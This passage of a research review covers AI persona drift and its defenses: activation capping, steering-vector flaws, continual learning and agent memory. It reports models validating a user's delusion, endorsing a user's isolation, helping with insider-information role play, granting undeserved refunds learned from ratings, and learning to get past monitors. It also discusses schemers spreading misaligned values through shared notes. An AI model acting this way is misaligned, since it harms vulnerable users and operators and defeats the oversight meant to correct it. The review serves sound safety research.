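Lu and colleagues then asked what moves a model along the axis. They converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The predictions were good, with an *R*² (the share of the variation they account for, where 1 is perfect) between 0.53 and 0.77. The same embeddings were poor at predicting the change in position since the previous reply, with an *R*² of 0.10.

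The two results are consistent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an emotional message moves the model to position 2 and a technical one moves it to 8, wherever it was before. The latest message then predicts the position perfectly but not the change, because an emotional message moves the model by −6 after a technical message and by 0 after another emotional one. If drift accumulated instead, with each emotional message pushing the model one step further, the latest message would predict the change better than the position.

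So the model's position seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on the conversation before it. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved them away from it.

One weakness is that users' messages also depend on the conversation so far. People seldom open a chat by saying they will never talk to anyone else again, so in the regression, a message like that also carries information about the history. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Sending the late messages in empty conversations would help separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history.

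One of the paper's own examples suggests that earlier turns do have some effect on a model's position. A user instructed Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen's position moved far from the assistant end. It took several ordinary questions about how to do research as a hobby trader to bring it back. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

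If the result holds more widely, simply changing the subject can reverse much of this drift while the weights stay fixed. It also means that a defense tested in such conversations has only had to counteract the influence of the current text.

### How capping works

Ordinary steering pushes the activations all the time, including when nothing is wrong. Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which pushes only when the projection onto the assistant axis falls below a threshold τ:

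$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Take a space with just two dimensions, let *v* = (1, 0), and set τ = 1. If the activation is *h* = (−3, 2), its projection is −3, which is 4 below the threshold. The minimum of −4 and 0 is −4, so the rule adds 4 times *v*, and the result is (1, 2). The second number, which might carry the subject of the reply, hasn't changed. If *h* = (4, 2), the projection is already above the threshold, the minimum is 0, and nothing happens. Ordinary steering with the same push would have turned (4, 2) into (8, 2). (The rule assumes that *v* has length 1. Despite the name "capping", it sets a floor on how assistant-like the activations can be.)

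The team tried four values for τ, each a percentile of the projections of 912,000 recorded replies, some from the default assistant and some from other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

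The main safety test used 1,100 prompts with instructions to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary for general readers. This reduction is relative, so a model that gave harmful answers to 70% of the prompts without capping would still give them to 28% after a 60% cut.

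Scores held up on four tests, which measured instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers included the last because they suspected capping might make models colder. A few settings improved some scores slightly. But the team chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the scores are probably a little too high.

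Capping may also affect many ordinary replies, although Anthropic's summary describes it as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave the normal range. The chosen threshold was close to the *average* projection of the default assistant's replies. Unless those projections are very skewed, a large share of them would fall below the threshold and be adjusted slightly.

### Four conversations

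The evidence on long conversations comes from case studies. The researchers recorded four conversations in which a model behaved badly, then replayed the same user messages with capping on.

In one conversation, the user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user mentioned that family members were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, its replies were more measured. In two others, a distressed user withdrew from other people. Without capping, Qwen promised to be with one user forever, and Llama endorsed the other's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognized its user's suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. In the fourth, the broker conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical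 requests or suggested legal alternatives.

These are the kinds of failure that OpenAI described and Allan Brooks experienced, so it matters that capping prevented them. But four hand-picked conversations can't show how often capping would work. The user in a replay also never reacts to the new replies, whereas a real user might push harder or leave if the chatbot suddenly became more cautious.

### What the axis doesn't measure

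The support agent that refunds everything is polite, helpful and professional. It doesn't resemble a ghost or a bard, so its activations may well stay at the assistant end throughout, in which case capping would do nothing. Lu and colleagues designed the method to hold a character steady, and a rule such as a 30-day limit isn't part of the character.

Capping could also work against an operator who wants the model to play a character. In the persona study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models drifted from their assigned roles toward their default behavior. A cap on the assistant axis would probably speed up that drift, which would help with refusals but make it harder for users to keep talking to a character such as Lestat de Lioncourt.

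Steering toward a trait that sounds safe can backfire too. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that, of all the traits tested in Llama 3.1 8B, conscientiousness had the direction that pointed furthest away from the direction for refusal. Steering the model to be more conscientious therefore made it less inclined to refuse. In one model, a prosocial persona was the most vulnerable to harmful requests when researchers created it by steering, more so than a persona built from manipulative and callous traits.

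### Fragile directions

Two papers from October 2026 found flaws in directions computed by subtracting one average from another, the method used to find the assistant axis. Both papers studied models whose weights stayed fixed.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often. They built ordinary steering vectors from 20 pairs of examples and added them to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In two of the models, the vectors made refusals less frequent. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering, but only 36% with the worst vector. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 62% to as low as 24%.

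The team traced the trouble to a small part of each vector. They measured how strongly a model's behavior responds to a slight change of the steering vector in each direction, using the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). In a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes caused large and erratic swings. The remedy is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along them:

$$v_{\text{cleaned}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle v, e_i \rangle\, e_i$$

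Here *e*₁ to *e*ₖ are the sharp directions, and the main tests used 15 of them. They held only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector pointed in almost the same direction as the original. With the cleaned vector, Qwen refused 88% to 98% of harmful requests and Llama refused 74% to 76%. The cleaned vectors did better in all 25 conditions the team tested, though each condition had only 50 replies.

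In one Qwen test, reversing a vector that worked backward brought refusals to 68%, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. Cleaning also helps attackers who can access the activations. When the researchers subtracted the cleaned vector from Qwen's activations instead of adding it, the model failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests, compared with 68% for the ordinary vector.

It is unclear how far this applies to capping. Azizi and colleagues tested only added vectors. The assistant axis is also based on hundreds of roles and far more replies, rather than 20 pairs, and the capped models did become safer. But nearly all of the damage in their tests came from a part of the vector so small that comparing the directions of the two vectors would hardly reveal it.

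*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different flaw, which is that a steering direction can pick up the topic of the examples used to build it. If most of the polite examples are about cooking, the politeness direction will point partly toward cooking. To test this, the team deliberately took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. A direction built from averages then lined up closely with the topic (a similarity of 0.85, where 1 is identical), and its steering score fell by 46%. Their remedy compares the target with many other concepts and keeps only the directions in which the target varies more than the others do. This cut the similarity to 0.07 and the drop in steering score to 12%.

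They also tested steering over 20-turn conversations, which is rare in this field. Qwen3-8B had to keep expressing a given concept while the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions. The table gives the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept.

| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 36% | 10% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Steering with the cleaned direction | 93% | 80% |

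Constant steering can evidently cause its own drift. With the ordinary vector, replies got stuck repeating themselves. With the cleaned vector, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose slightly, from 95% to 98%, so the decline in the table came from worse writing. The test covered only five concepts on one small model, and none of the methods repeated the instruction during the conversation.

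### Steering whole teams of agents

In November 2026, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues extended steering to teams of ten or twelve agents in *Drift No More* (not the similarly named paper by Dongre and colleagues). They measured how closely an agent's activations matched directions for its task, its role and the current state of the work. Over 14,832 turns, the match was about 0.80 in turns that a judge model rated coherent and about 0.43 in turns it rated as drifted, with all three kinds of match falling together.

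Their system, ATLAS, amplifies the part of the activations that already lies along these directions, by at most 15% per direction. This can strengthen a fading signal but, unlike capping, can't restore one that has disappeared. ATLAS also updates the directions that represent the state of the work after every turn, so old information loses influence.

On a test of memory in long group conversations, ATLAS scored 54.1%, and the best competing system scored 49.3%. With only the steering step removed, ATLAS still scored 52.1%, so steering accounted for 2.0 points of its 4.8-point lead. Removing the agent that monitors the others lowered the score more, by 4.5 points. When the researchers steered with only one or two of the three sets of directions, every score fell below 52.1%, so incomplete steering was worse than none.

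### Who could use it

These methods need access to a model's activations, which a provider has, but Lu and colleagues list using them in real products as an open problem. They did not test any frontier models, and none of the models they tested used extended reasoning, which they switched off in Qwen.

A shop that ran its own open model could try to build a direction for refunds instead of relying on the assistant axis. It would take the difference between the average activations for replies that apply the 30-day limit and those for replies that bend it. But agents may bend the limit mostly when a parcel has arrived late. The direction would then partly represent late parcels, and capping activity along it could change how the agent talks about deliveries without making it stricter about refunds.

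## Why might a defense stop working once the system learns?

Developers currently apply their main safety measures last. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it and release it with fixed weights, so every new conversation starts from the version they tested. If the system keeps learning after release, what it learns comes after those measures and can weaken them. Whether a particular defense keeps working depends on what it needs to stay the same.

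### Who changes the model last

This argument comes from *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the LessWrong forum. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while people use it. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls the current position of safety measures a "last-mover advantage" and describes what else developers would lose with it.

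Tests before release would become less informative, because an agent that has worked for months has a memory full of events that led to one another, and developers can't easily invent such a memory for a test. Removing dangerous information from the training data would also help less, because the agent could learn the same information later from users. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset. Monitoring could also become less effective if the agent learns from the scores a monitor gives its replies, because this in effect trains it to get past the monitor. The shop's support agent, for instance, might learn to offer refunds in words that the filter lets through.

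A long conversation also comes after safety training and can outweigh it, but the next chat starts again from the tested model unless the agent saves what it has learned.

The argument doesn't apply equally to every defense. A reminder, a filter or an activation cap acts while the agent is replying, so it still comes after everything the agent has learned. These defenses could instead fail because the agent has changed since they were designed.

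Developers can also keep working on a model after release. The LessWrong post suggests giving a learning agent a little more training in its intended character each day before it resumes work. Developers could also hold back an update until a monitor has approved the reply that the update is based on.

How much effectiveness defenses lose depends on how far updates can move the agent from the tested version, and on whether people can read those updates. Notes are easier to read than weights. According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, but open-source developers will probably do so once continual learning is widespread, and companies may use such agents internally for difficult research.

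### Three routes to changed goals

Learning could change an agent's goals as well as its skills. The LessWrong post describes three ways this might happen, and the most direct is training on data that nobody selected for safety. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behavior. Afterward, the agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad behavior, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their time. A habit learned this way, such as the support agent's refunds, might then lead to other bad behavior, because fine-tuning a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, has many unexpected triggers.

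A defense might also stop working because the agent reflects on its goals. An agent with conflicting goals may settle the conflict by adopting a simpler, broader goal that seems to cover them all. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematization. For example, a person who starts with everyday moral intuitions may become a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. The support agent might decide that the refund policy exists to keep customers happy, and then ignore it whenever it makes a customer unhappy. A learning agent can save such a conclusion for later chats.

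Goals could also spread between copies of an agent through shared notes or weights. Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025) warns that long-term memory could turn an AI that schemes occasionally, or not at all, into one that schemes consistently. Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because an agent that has it has a reason to pass it on. Text memory may be riskier than weights, since an agent can copy notes much more easily than it can steal its own weights.

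The evidence for these routes is uneven. Fine-tuning experiments support the first, and the refund habit that Shao and colleagues described is a mild version of it that occurs in memory. The case for reflection relies mostly on analogies with human reasoning, and according to the post, several researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger a change of values. The known examples of spreading are indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona in other chats.

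Behavior can change even if the agent's goals don't. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that new beliefs change how an agent applies the values it already has. An agent trained to be helpful and honest toward people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and remember this. The support agent could save the note "A late parcel counts as a faulty product." The refund rule would still be in its system prompt, and a reminder would repeat it accurately, but the agent would now apply it to many more orders.

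Herd thinks it would be difficult to block only the harmful lessons, because they are hard to separate from very useful ones. For example, a good new employee would also write down what counts as faulty. The article's examples of shifting values are anecdotes that Herd had not checked closely, but the later memory experiments by Shao and colleagues make the concern more concrete.

### Objections and research proposals

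The best objection in the comments on the LessWrong post is that an overseer can learn too. If a monitor keeps improving alongside the agent, the agent has less chance to exploit a fixed weakness, such as a judge's preference for polite answers. This is a gap in the post's argument, which mostly pairs a changing agent with a fixed defense. But a learning monitor could also drift, and someone would then have to check it, which is why the post prefers to keep a trusted monitor's weights fixed.

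The same commenter suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its replies do. This seems plausible as long as the agent doesn't write its notes to please whoever reads them. The commenter also notes that the post omits wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. According to the reply, wireheading did deserve a mention, but it can also happen during ordinary training.

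The sequence's research proposals aim mainly to keep learning readable and reversible. They include memory that people can inspect and edit, and experiments in which researchers train conflicting goals into a model and watch how it resolves them. Another proposal is to let a learning agent write its replies until the total divergence between its word choices and those of the tested version passes a limit, when the tested version would take over. Researchers could also let copies of a system learn through many simulated sessions before release to see how their behavior develops. However, small differences in experience might lead to very different behavior, so a few simulated histories could miss an important one.

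### Testing a model that keeps changing

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card with its safety test results. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) points out that these tests examine a fixed model, take place before deployment and cost too much to repeat continually. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

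The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a safety test result could stop being accurate. A coding assistant passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that people who push back usually deserve an answer. After thousands of such exchanges, it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

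Frequent testing creates its own problem if the assistant also learns from the tests. It may learn to pass them without becoming any safer.

The Oxford article presents the coding assistant as a scenario and reports no experiment. It also limits the problem to changes in the weights, on the grounds that an operator can delete a harmful document from memory. That understates the risk from memory. Saved strategies made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse less often, and a safety test run with an empty memory would have missed this change.

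One of the article's proposals is to limit how far a model may move from its tested state and to repeat the tests if it passes that limit. Choosing what to measure is the hard part, because a small change inside a model can have a large effect on its behavior.

Chan lists some methods that might still work, including classifiers that run during use, probes, and metamorphic tests. A metamorphic test checks that a model's answer stays the same when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. If the shop extended its refund period from 30 days to 60, a test with fixed correct answers would be out of date, but the shop could still check that a polite customer and a rude one get the same decision. Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied these methods to continual learning and that the methods probably won't be enough.

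### Is a context like a change in the weights?

Most of the defenses were tested on models with fixed weights. How well those results apply to systems that keep learning depends partly on how similar learning from context is to learning through weight updates.

Mathematically, the two can be equivalent for one token at a time. In a typical language model, each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes the result with a table of weights *W*. Suppose attention produces the list of numbers *a* for a token without the context, and *a*_C with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that this change to the weights has the same effect as the context:

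$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

With the changed weights, the network treats *a* exactly as it would have treated *a*_C, because (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*_C.

The weight change that reproduces the context's effect on one token may not work for the next. Suppose each token is represented by two numbers and *W* leaves its input unchanged. If the context turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), the formula gives a change to *W* that adds twice the first number to the second. If the context turns the next token from (0, 1) into (0, 3), that token needs a different change, because the first one leaves (0, 1) as it is.

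*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the designs of current models and tested it on two small Gemma 3 models. When the researchers removed the prompt and adjusted the weights to compensate, the models gave almost the same output as before, but the researchers had to recalculate the weights for every token.

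Dherin and colleagues also compared these calculated changes with real fine-tuning, in a model trained on a simple numerical task. The calculated changes and fine-tuning reduced the model's errors in similar ways and changed its weights in similar directions. In a one-layer model, a single fixed weight change nearly reproduced a context's effect on new questions, but Dherin and colleagues suggest that, in general, no single change can reproduce it exactly. A fine-tuned model must use the same weights for every token, so the theory doesn't show that fine-tuning on a drifted chat would reproduce the drift.

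### Writing a context into the weights

More practical evidence comes from methods that deliberately turn a context into a lasting change. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) start with a model that does better with a certain text in its context, such as the documentation for a new programming library. In most tasks, the model reads the text, writes questions that the text would help with, and answers them. A copy of the model then learns to produce similar outputs and activations without seeing the text. Training changes only a small set of newly added weights.

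The team measures success by the share of the context's benefit that remains once the context is gone:

$$\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{S_{\text{updated}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{context}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

Each *S* is a test score. If a model scores 20 by itself, 80 with the context and 74 after the update, the rate is (74 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 90%.

The test closest to behavioral drift used instructions of roughly 350 tokens that gave a model a power-seeking or psychopathic tendency. After the update, two models showed about 95 to 100% of the effect without the instructions. A short text that changes a model's character for one conversation can therefore be turned into a weight change with nearly the same effect. The team checked that the power-seeking model's replies were still fluent, but not whether it had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

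The method was less successful with other material. When two Qwen models had to learn several programming libraries at once, it kept 47 to 74% of the benefit. On a set of customer-service tasks, one version of the method kept 38.5%, and another left the model worse than it had been originally. (The context had raised the success rate there by only 4.4 points, so those percentages are unstable.)

Zhang and colleagues also added 50 facts to a model one after another. The better version of their method kept 88.9% of the benefit and 99.8% of the model's performance on other tasks. It rehearsed questions about earlier facts during each update. With rehearsal, accuracy on early facts stayed above 96% after 25 further updates. Without rehearsal, it was 40.5% in one version and 8.0% in the other, even though the team had frozen the weights added for those facts.

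Freezing the weights that safety training set might therefore fail to protect the behavior, because later additions can change how the model uses those weights. But the experiment tested facts, not safety habits, which may be easier or harder to disturb.

A shop could use such a method so that its agent doesn't have to reread old chats, but this could copy a generous habit into the weights along with the useful lessons. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, since they wrote their contexts to produce a chosen improvement or behavior instead of using conversations that had drifted.

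### Where the likeness ends

Information can affect a model differently when it is in the context than when it has been trained into the weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models matching information either in context or through fine-tuning. Models generally applied the information more flexibly to new questions when it was in context. These questions included reversals, such as naming Ben's teacher after learning that Ana taught Ben. Fine-tuned models handled some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge, and they did better when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the facts in context.

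The Cortex experiments show a similar weakness in updated weights. After the 50 updates, both versions answered about 95% of direct questions about the new facts correctly, but on questions that required a further inference, one version scored only 49% and the other 31%.

Fine-tuning works better than learning from context on some narrower tasks. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on artificial languages with formal rules. Fine-tuned models did better on new examples from the language they had learned, but with either method, what the models learned carried over only to the most similar languages. Results from learning in context also varied much more from model to model. So an operator who knows how an agent drifts within a chat can't assume that fine-tuning on the same chat would have the same effect.

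Fine-tuning can also spread a behavior beyond the situation where the model learned it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examined four behaviors in two models and found that a behavior spread less when the training context was further from the model's default persona. If this pattern holds for the support agent, generosity learned in its ordinary assistant role could affect many other tasks, while generosity learned when playing a pirate might mostly be limited to that role. Training that preserved the default persona's behavior also limited the spread.

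A model that can tell from its context what task it is doing may be able to make more targeted changes to its weights, which could reduce damage to what it learned earlier. Chan describes tests of this idea in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

The most important practical difference between context and fine-tuning is that an operator can discard a context. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares the two by how much each improves a model's predictions. Researchers can delete part of a context, rerun the model on the rest and measure what the deleted part contributed. After fine-tuning on many examples, an operator can't so easily remove the effect of one example from the weights.

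Drift within a context is also easier to reverse than drift in the weights. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that changing the subject may undo much of the drift within a context, but a habit in the weights would remain. In the drift recurrence, that habit would raise the starting level of every new chat and might add more drift at each turn.

### What each defense assumes

The table's predictions are based on how each defense works, and experiments could prove any of them wrong. For example, a reminder might still overcome a habit in the weights if the agent gives recent instructions enough priority. The memory column assumes that the weights stay fixed.

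| Defense | What it depends on | If the change is in memory | If the change is in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | An intact rule and a model that still follows it | Helps, unless a saved note changes how the agent interprets the rule | Helps less as training makes the model less responsive to the rule |
| Restart | A clean starting state | Fails if the software reloads the bad notes | Fails unless the operator restores earlier weights |
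| Input filter | A recognizable bad input | Can stop harmful text before the agent saves it, but misses a habit that ordinary messages trigger | Can block harmful training data, but misses a habit that ordinary messages trigger |
| Safety training | Weights that later learning leaves alone | Remains in place, but saved notes can outweigh it | Erodes unless developers repeat it |
| Activation capping | A direction that keeps its meaning | Still limits changes of character, because the direction hasn't moved | Becomes unreliable if training changes what the direction represents |

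## Do the defenses work when the change is stored in memory?

Starting a new chat doesn't clear a habit that an agent has saved in its memory, and reminders undo only part of the damage. Defenses that act on the memory itself have done better in tests. Agents behaved more safely when they could correct misleading notes, or when each note carried a label showing whose claim it was based on. Turning memory off would remove the habit, but the agent would also lose everything useful it had learned.

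### How a saved habit comes back

Most agent memories work in a cycle. After a chat, the agent writes short notes about what happened. The software later merges overlapping notes. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and puts them in the context. What the agent does next then becomes material for more notes.

In the shop, the agent might write, "Refunded a late parcel, customer very happy." After a few similar chats, the software merges the notes into "Customers with late parcels get refunds." The next customer who mentions a late parcel also gets a refund, which adds another case supporting the note, and the cycle can continue without a large mistake at any step.

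*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a fixed library of documents, where an error affects only the answer that uses it, with memory that an agent rewrites itself, where errors can build up. Bad content can enter when the agent writes a note, the meaning can shift as it summarizes its own summaries, and retrieval can bring up conflicting notes.

Automatic forgetting may not help much. One method that Lam and colleagues describe gives each note a relevance score that falls over time, and deletes the note when the score gets too low:

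$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here Δτ is the time since the software last successfully retrieved the note, η sets how quickly the score falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. Suppose η is 30 days and κ is 1. A note last retrieved 90 days ago scores 0.05, while one retrieved yesterday scores 0.97. The refund note would stay because it comes up every day, but a warning about a rare kind of fraud might disappear.

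### What memory is worth

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much an agent gains from memory. The agents worked on 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, with about 700 policy documents to search. In almost every task, a program determined success by checking whether the bank's database ended up in the right state.

Each agent tried every task four times, starting with an empty memory. After each attempt, it wrote down a rule of the form "when this happens, do that." In one version, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The researchers then let each model read the notes the other had written from corrections. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

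| Model | No memory | Told only success or failure | Given corrections | Reading the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Mistral had over 60% fewer successes without memory than when it learned from corrections, and Sonnet had over a third fewer. These are large losses, but the test probably favored memory, because the same tasks came up repeatedly and memory gave no clear advantage the first time an agent tried one. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

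The feedback was also always correct, which it wouldn't be in a shop. Tablan and colleagues suggest that a customer confirming that a problem is solved could serve as the success signal. But a customer who has just received an undeserved refund would also say the problem is solved. The same learning process that helped the bank's agents could therefore teach the shop's agent to grant undeserved refunds.

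### One refund and a high rating

Shao and colleagues observed something like this in a simulation. They ran a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable at first, then became much less safe at round 60. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It had then started to associate refunds with high ratings.

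This sudden change differs from the gradual decline the team saw when models trained on their own data. It also makes occasional checks less reassuring, because a shop that tested its agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. But the result comes from one model in one scenario, with only ten requests at each checkpoint, so it doesn't show that memory usually causes sudden changes.

A broader test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw records of past actions and their ratings, then received a request for which the highly rated approach was wrong. In one example, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. The models chose unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average when they had the records, and never without them.

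Memory was clearly the cause here. But the researchers wrote the records by hand to make the wrong approach look successful, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

### Telling the agent not to trust its notes

Shao and colleagues then reminded agents that their memories were "for reference only" and that they had to decide independently. Unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

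The coding agent's refusal rate had dropped from 99.4% to 54.4% after it saved strategies from ordinary work. The same reminder raised the rate to 66.9%. The success rate of harmful requests, which had risen from 0.6% to 20.6% with memory, fell to 13.1%. The reminder undid about 28% of the damage, whether measured by refusals or by unsafe choices.

A general warning can also make memory less useful. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, gave agents notes that they needed to complete a task. In half the cases the user had authorized the action, and in the other half the information came from a source that couldn't authorize it. A warning that memory might be unreliable nearly halved unauthorized actions, from 50.3% to 26.2% of cases, but it also nearly halved authorized actions, from 49.4% to 26.1%.

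Reminders can work better when the memory contains something the operator wants to preserve. *AI YOU Town* (2026) repeated the 100-turn persona test by Luz de Araujo and colleagues with a memory that the software refreshed periodically. Every measure of persona improved compared with a fixed persona prompt and the full history, with the largest gains in style (0.91 points) and knowledge of the character (0.85).

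The researchers also had agents play 100 turns of Werewolf, a game in which players accuse and try to persuade one another. Refreshing the memory reduced personality changes in three of four models. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had hardly changed without the refreshes. In a separate test of AI companions, *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that organized memory kept four models closer to their personas than the raw conversation history did.

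These results are probably better evidence about reinjection than about memory, because refreshing the memory puts the character description back into the recent context. Like any reminder, refreshing would preserve a bad description as well as a good one.

A saved conversation history is also an unreliable substitute for standing instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a software fault that dropped an agent's system-level persona instructions when a session resumed. The remaining conversation sometimes maintained the persona and sometimes undermined it.

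### Letting the agent correct its notes

An agent could instead fix a bad note before using it. Xie and colleagues tested this in MemEvoBench with 108 questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 workflow tasks that required tools such as email. Some notes in the agents' memories were misleading. One might say, for example, that coffee had relieved someone's migraine but leave out the medical cautions.

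Each test had three rounds, and the agent's replies went into its memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized careful answers. Some agents had no defense, some received a safety prompt telling them to question their notes, and others had a tool for rewriting misleading notes. The table shows the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses that were unsafe in the third round.

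| Defense | Questions, no feedback | Questions, biased feedback | Workflows, no feedback | Workflows, biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| Safety prompt | 32.0% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Correction tool | 14.0% | 30.0% | 62.7% | 74.7% |

The correction tool worked much better than the prompt, especially on questions. Without any memory, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 21.2% of the third-round questions. With memory and the tool, it gave fewer unsafe answers than that when there was no biased feedback, but more when there was.

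Part of this success may have come from web search. Agents with the correction tool could search the web when answering questions but not when carrying out workflows. The results don't separate the benefit of editing notes from the benefit of checking facts.

Memory may also have caused fewer of the workflow failures, in which case correcting notes would prevent fewer of them. Two Qwen models failed about as often when tested on the workflows without memory. The smaller one gave unsafe responses in 89.2% of third-round tasks with or without memory.

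The results without memory also make the apparent drift over time harder to interpret. Even without memory, the smaller Qwen's failure rate rose from 78.3% in the first round to 89.2% in the third, so the later tasks may have been harder. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose to 94.0% under biased feedback, but it also rose from 75.9% to 84.3% without that feedback, so the full rise overstates the feedback's effect.

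It is fairer to compare the same round with and without biased feedback. Averaged over all nine models and both kinds of task, the third-round failure rate was about 88% with biased feedback and 80% without it. Biased feedback does seem to raise the failure rate, but by less than the rise from round to round suggests.

Most models also became worse at spotting misleading notes as the rounds went on. An agent that edits its own memory may therefore do so less reliably as bad notes accumulate.

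### When merging hides who said something

Merging notes is a kind of summarizing. Just as compaction can lose rules, merging can keep a claim but lose track of who made it, which Zhan and colleagues call authority collapse. For example, the note "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from someone else's report. The agent should change the address on the account only if the user made the statement, but the note is the same in both cases.

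To measure the problem, the team created 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorize the later action. The team tested seven ways of writing memories, each with seven models. Most of these methods were based on widely used systems.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it saved none of the unauthorized claims.

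That count overstates how uniform the problem was, because a single bad note was enough to include a combination. On average, the systems saved 17.8% of the unauthorized claims with too much authority, saved 8.2% with their limits intact, and did not save the other 74.0%. So when a system saved an unauthorized claim, it gave the claim too much authority about two-thirds of the time. The share of all unauthorized claims that were saved with too much authority ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5, which saved few of these claims, to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

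Once a note's source was missing, agents took the action in about half the cases, whether or not the user had authorized it. Mentioning the source in the note's wording only reduced unauthorized actions to 40.5% of cases. A separate label stating the note's authority reduced them to 5.8%, while authorized actions rose slightly to 53.9%.

The team then tested automatic labeling. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes and acted on them, and Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that supported each note so that the software could choose the label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none. Authorized actions rose only from 139 to 140, partly because a label can't restore information that the agent never saved.

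This is the strongest result for any memory defense here, but it wouldn't solve the shop's problem by itself. The test labeled anything the user said as authorized, so a customer's false claim that late parcels always qualify for refunds would get past the defense. The shop would need labels that let customers change their own addresses but not the refund policy.

Lessons that the agent draws from customer ratings are harder to label. If the shop doesn't let these lessons guide decisions, it loses much of the learning that Tablan and colleagues measured. If it does, the refund habit can get past the defense.

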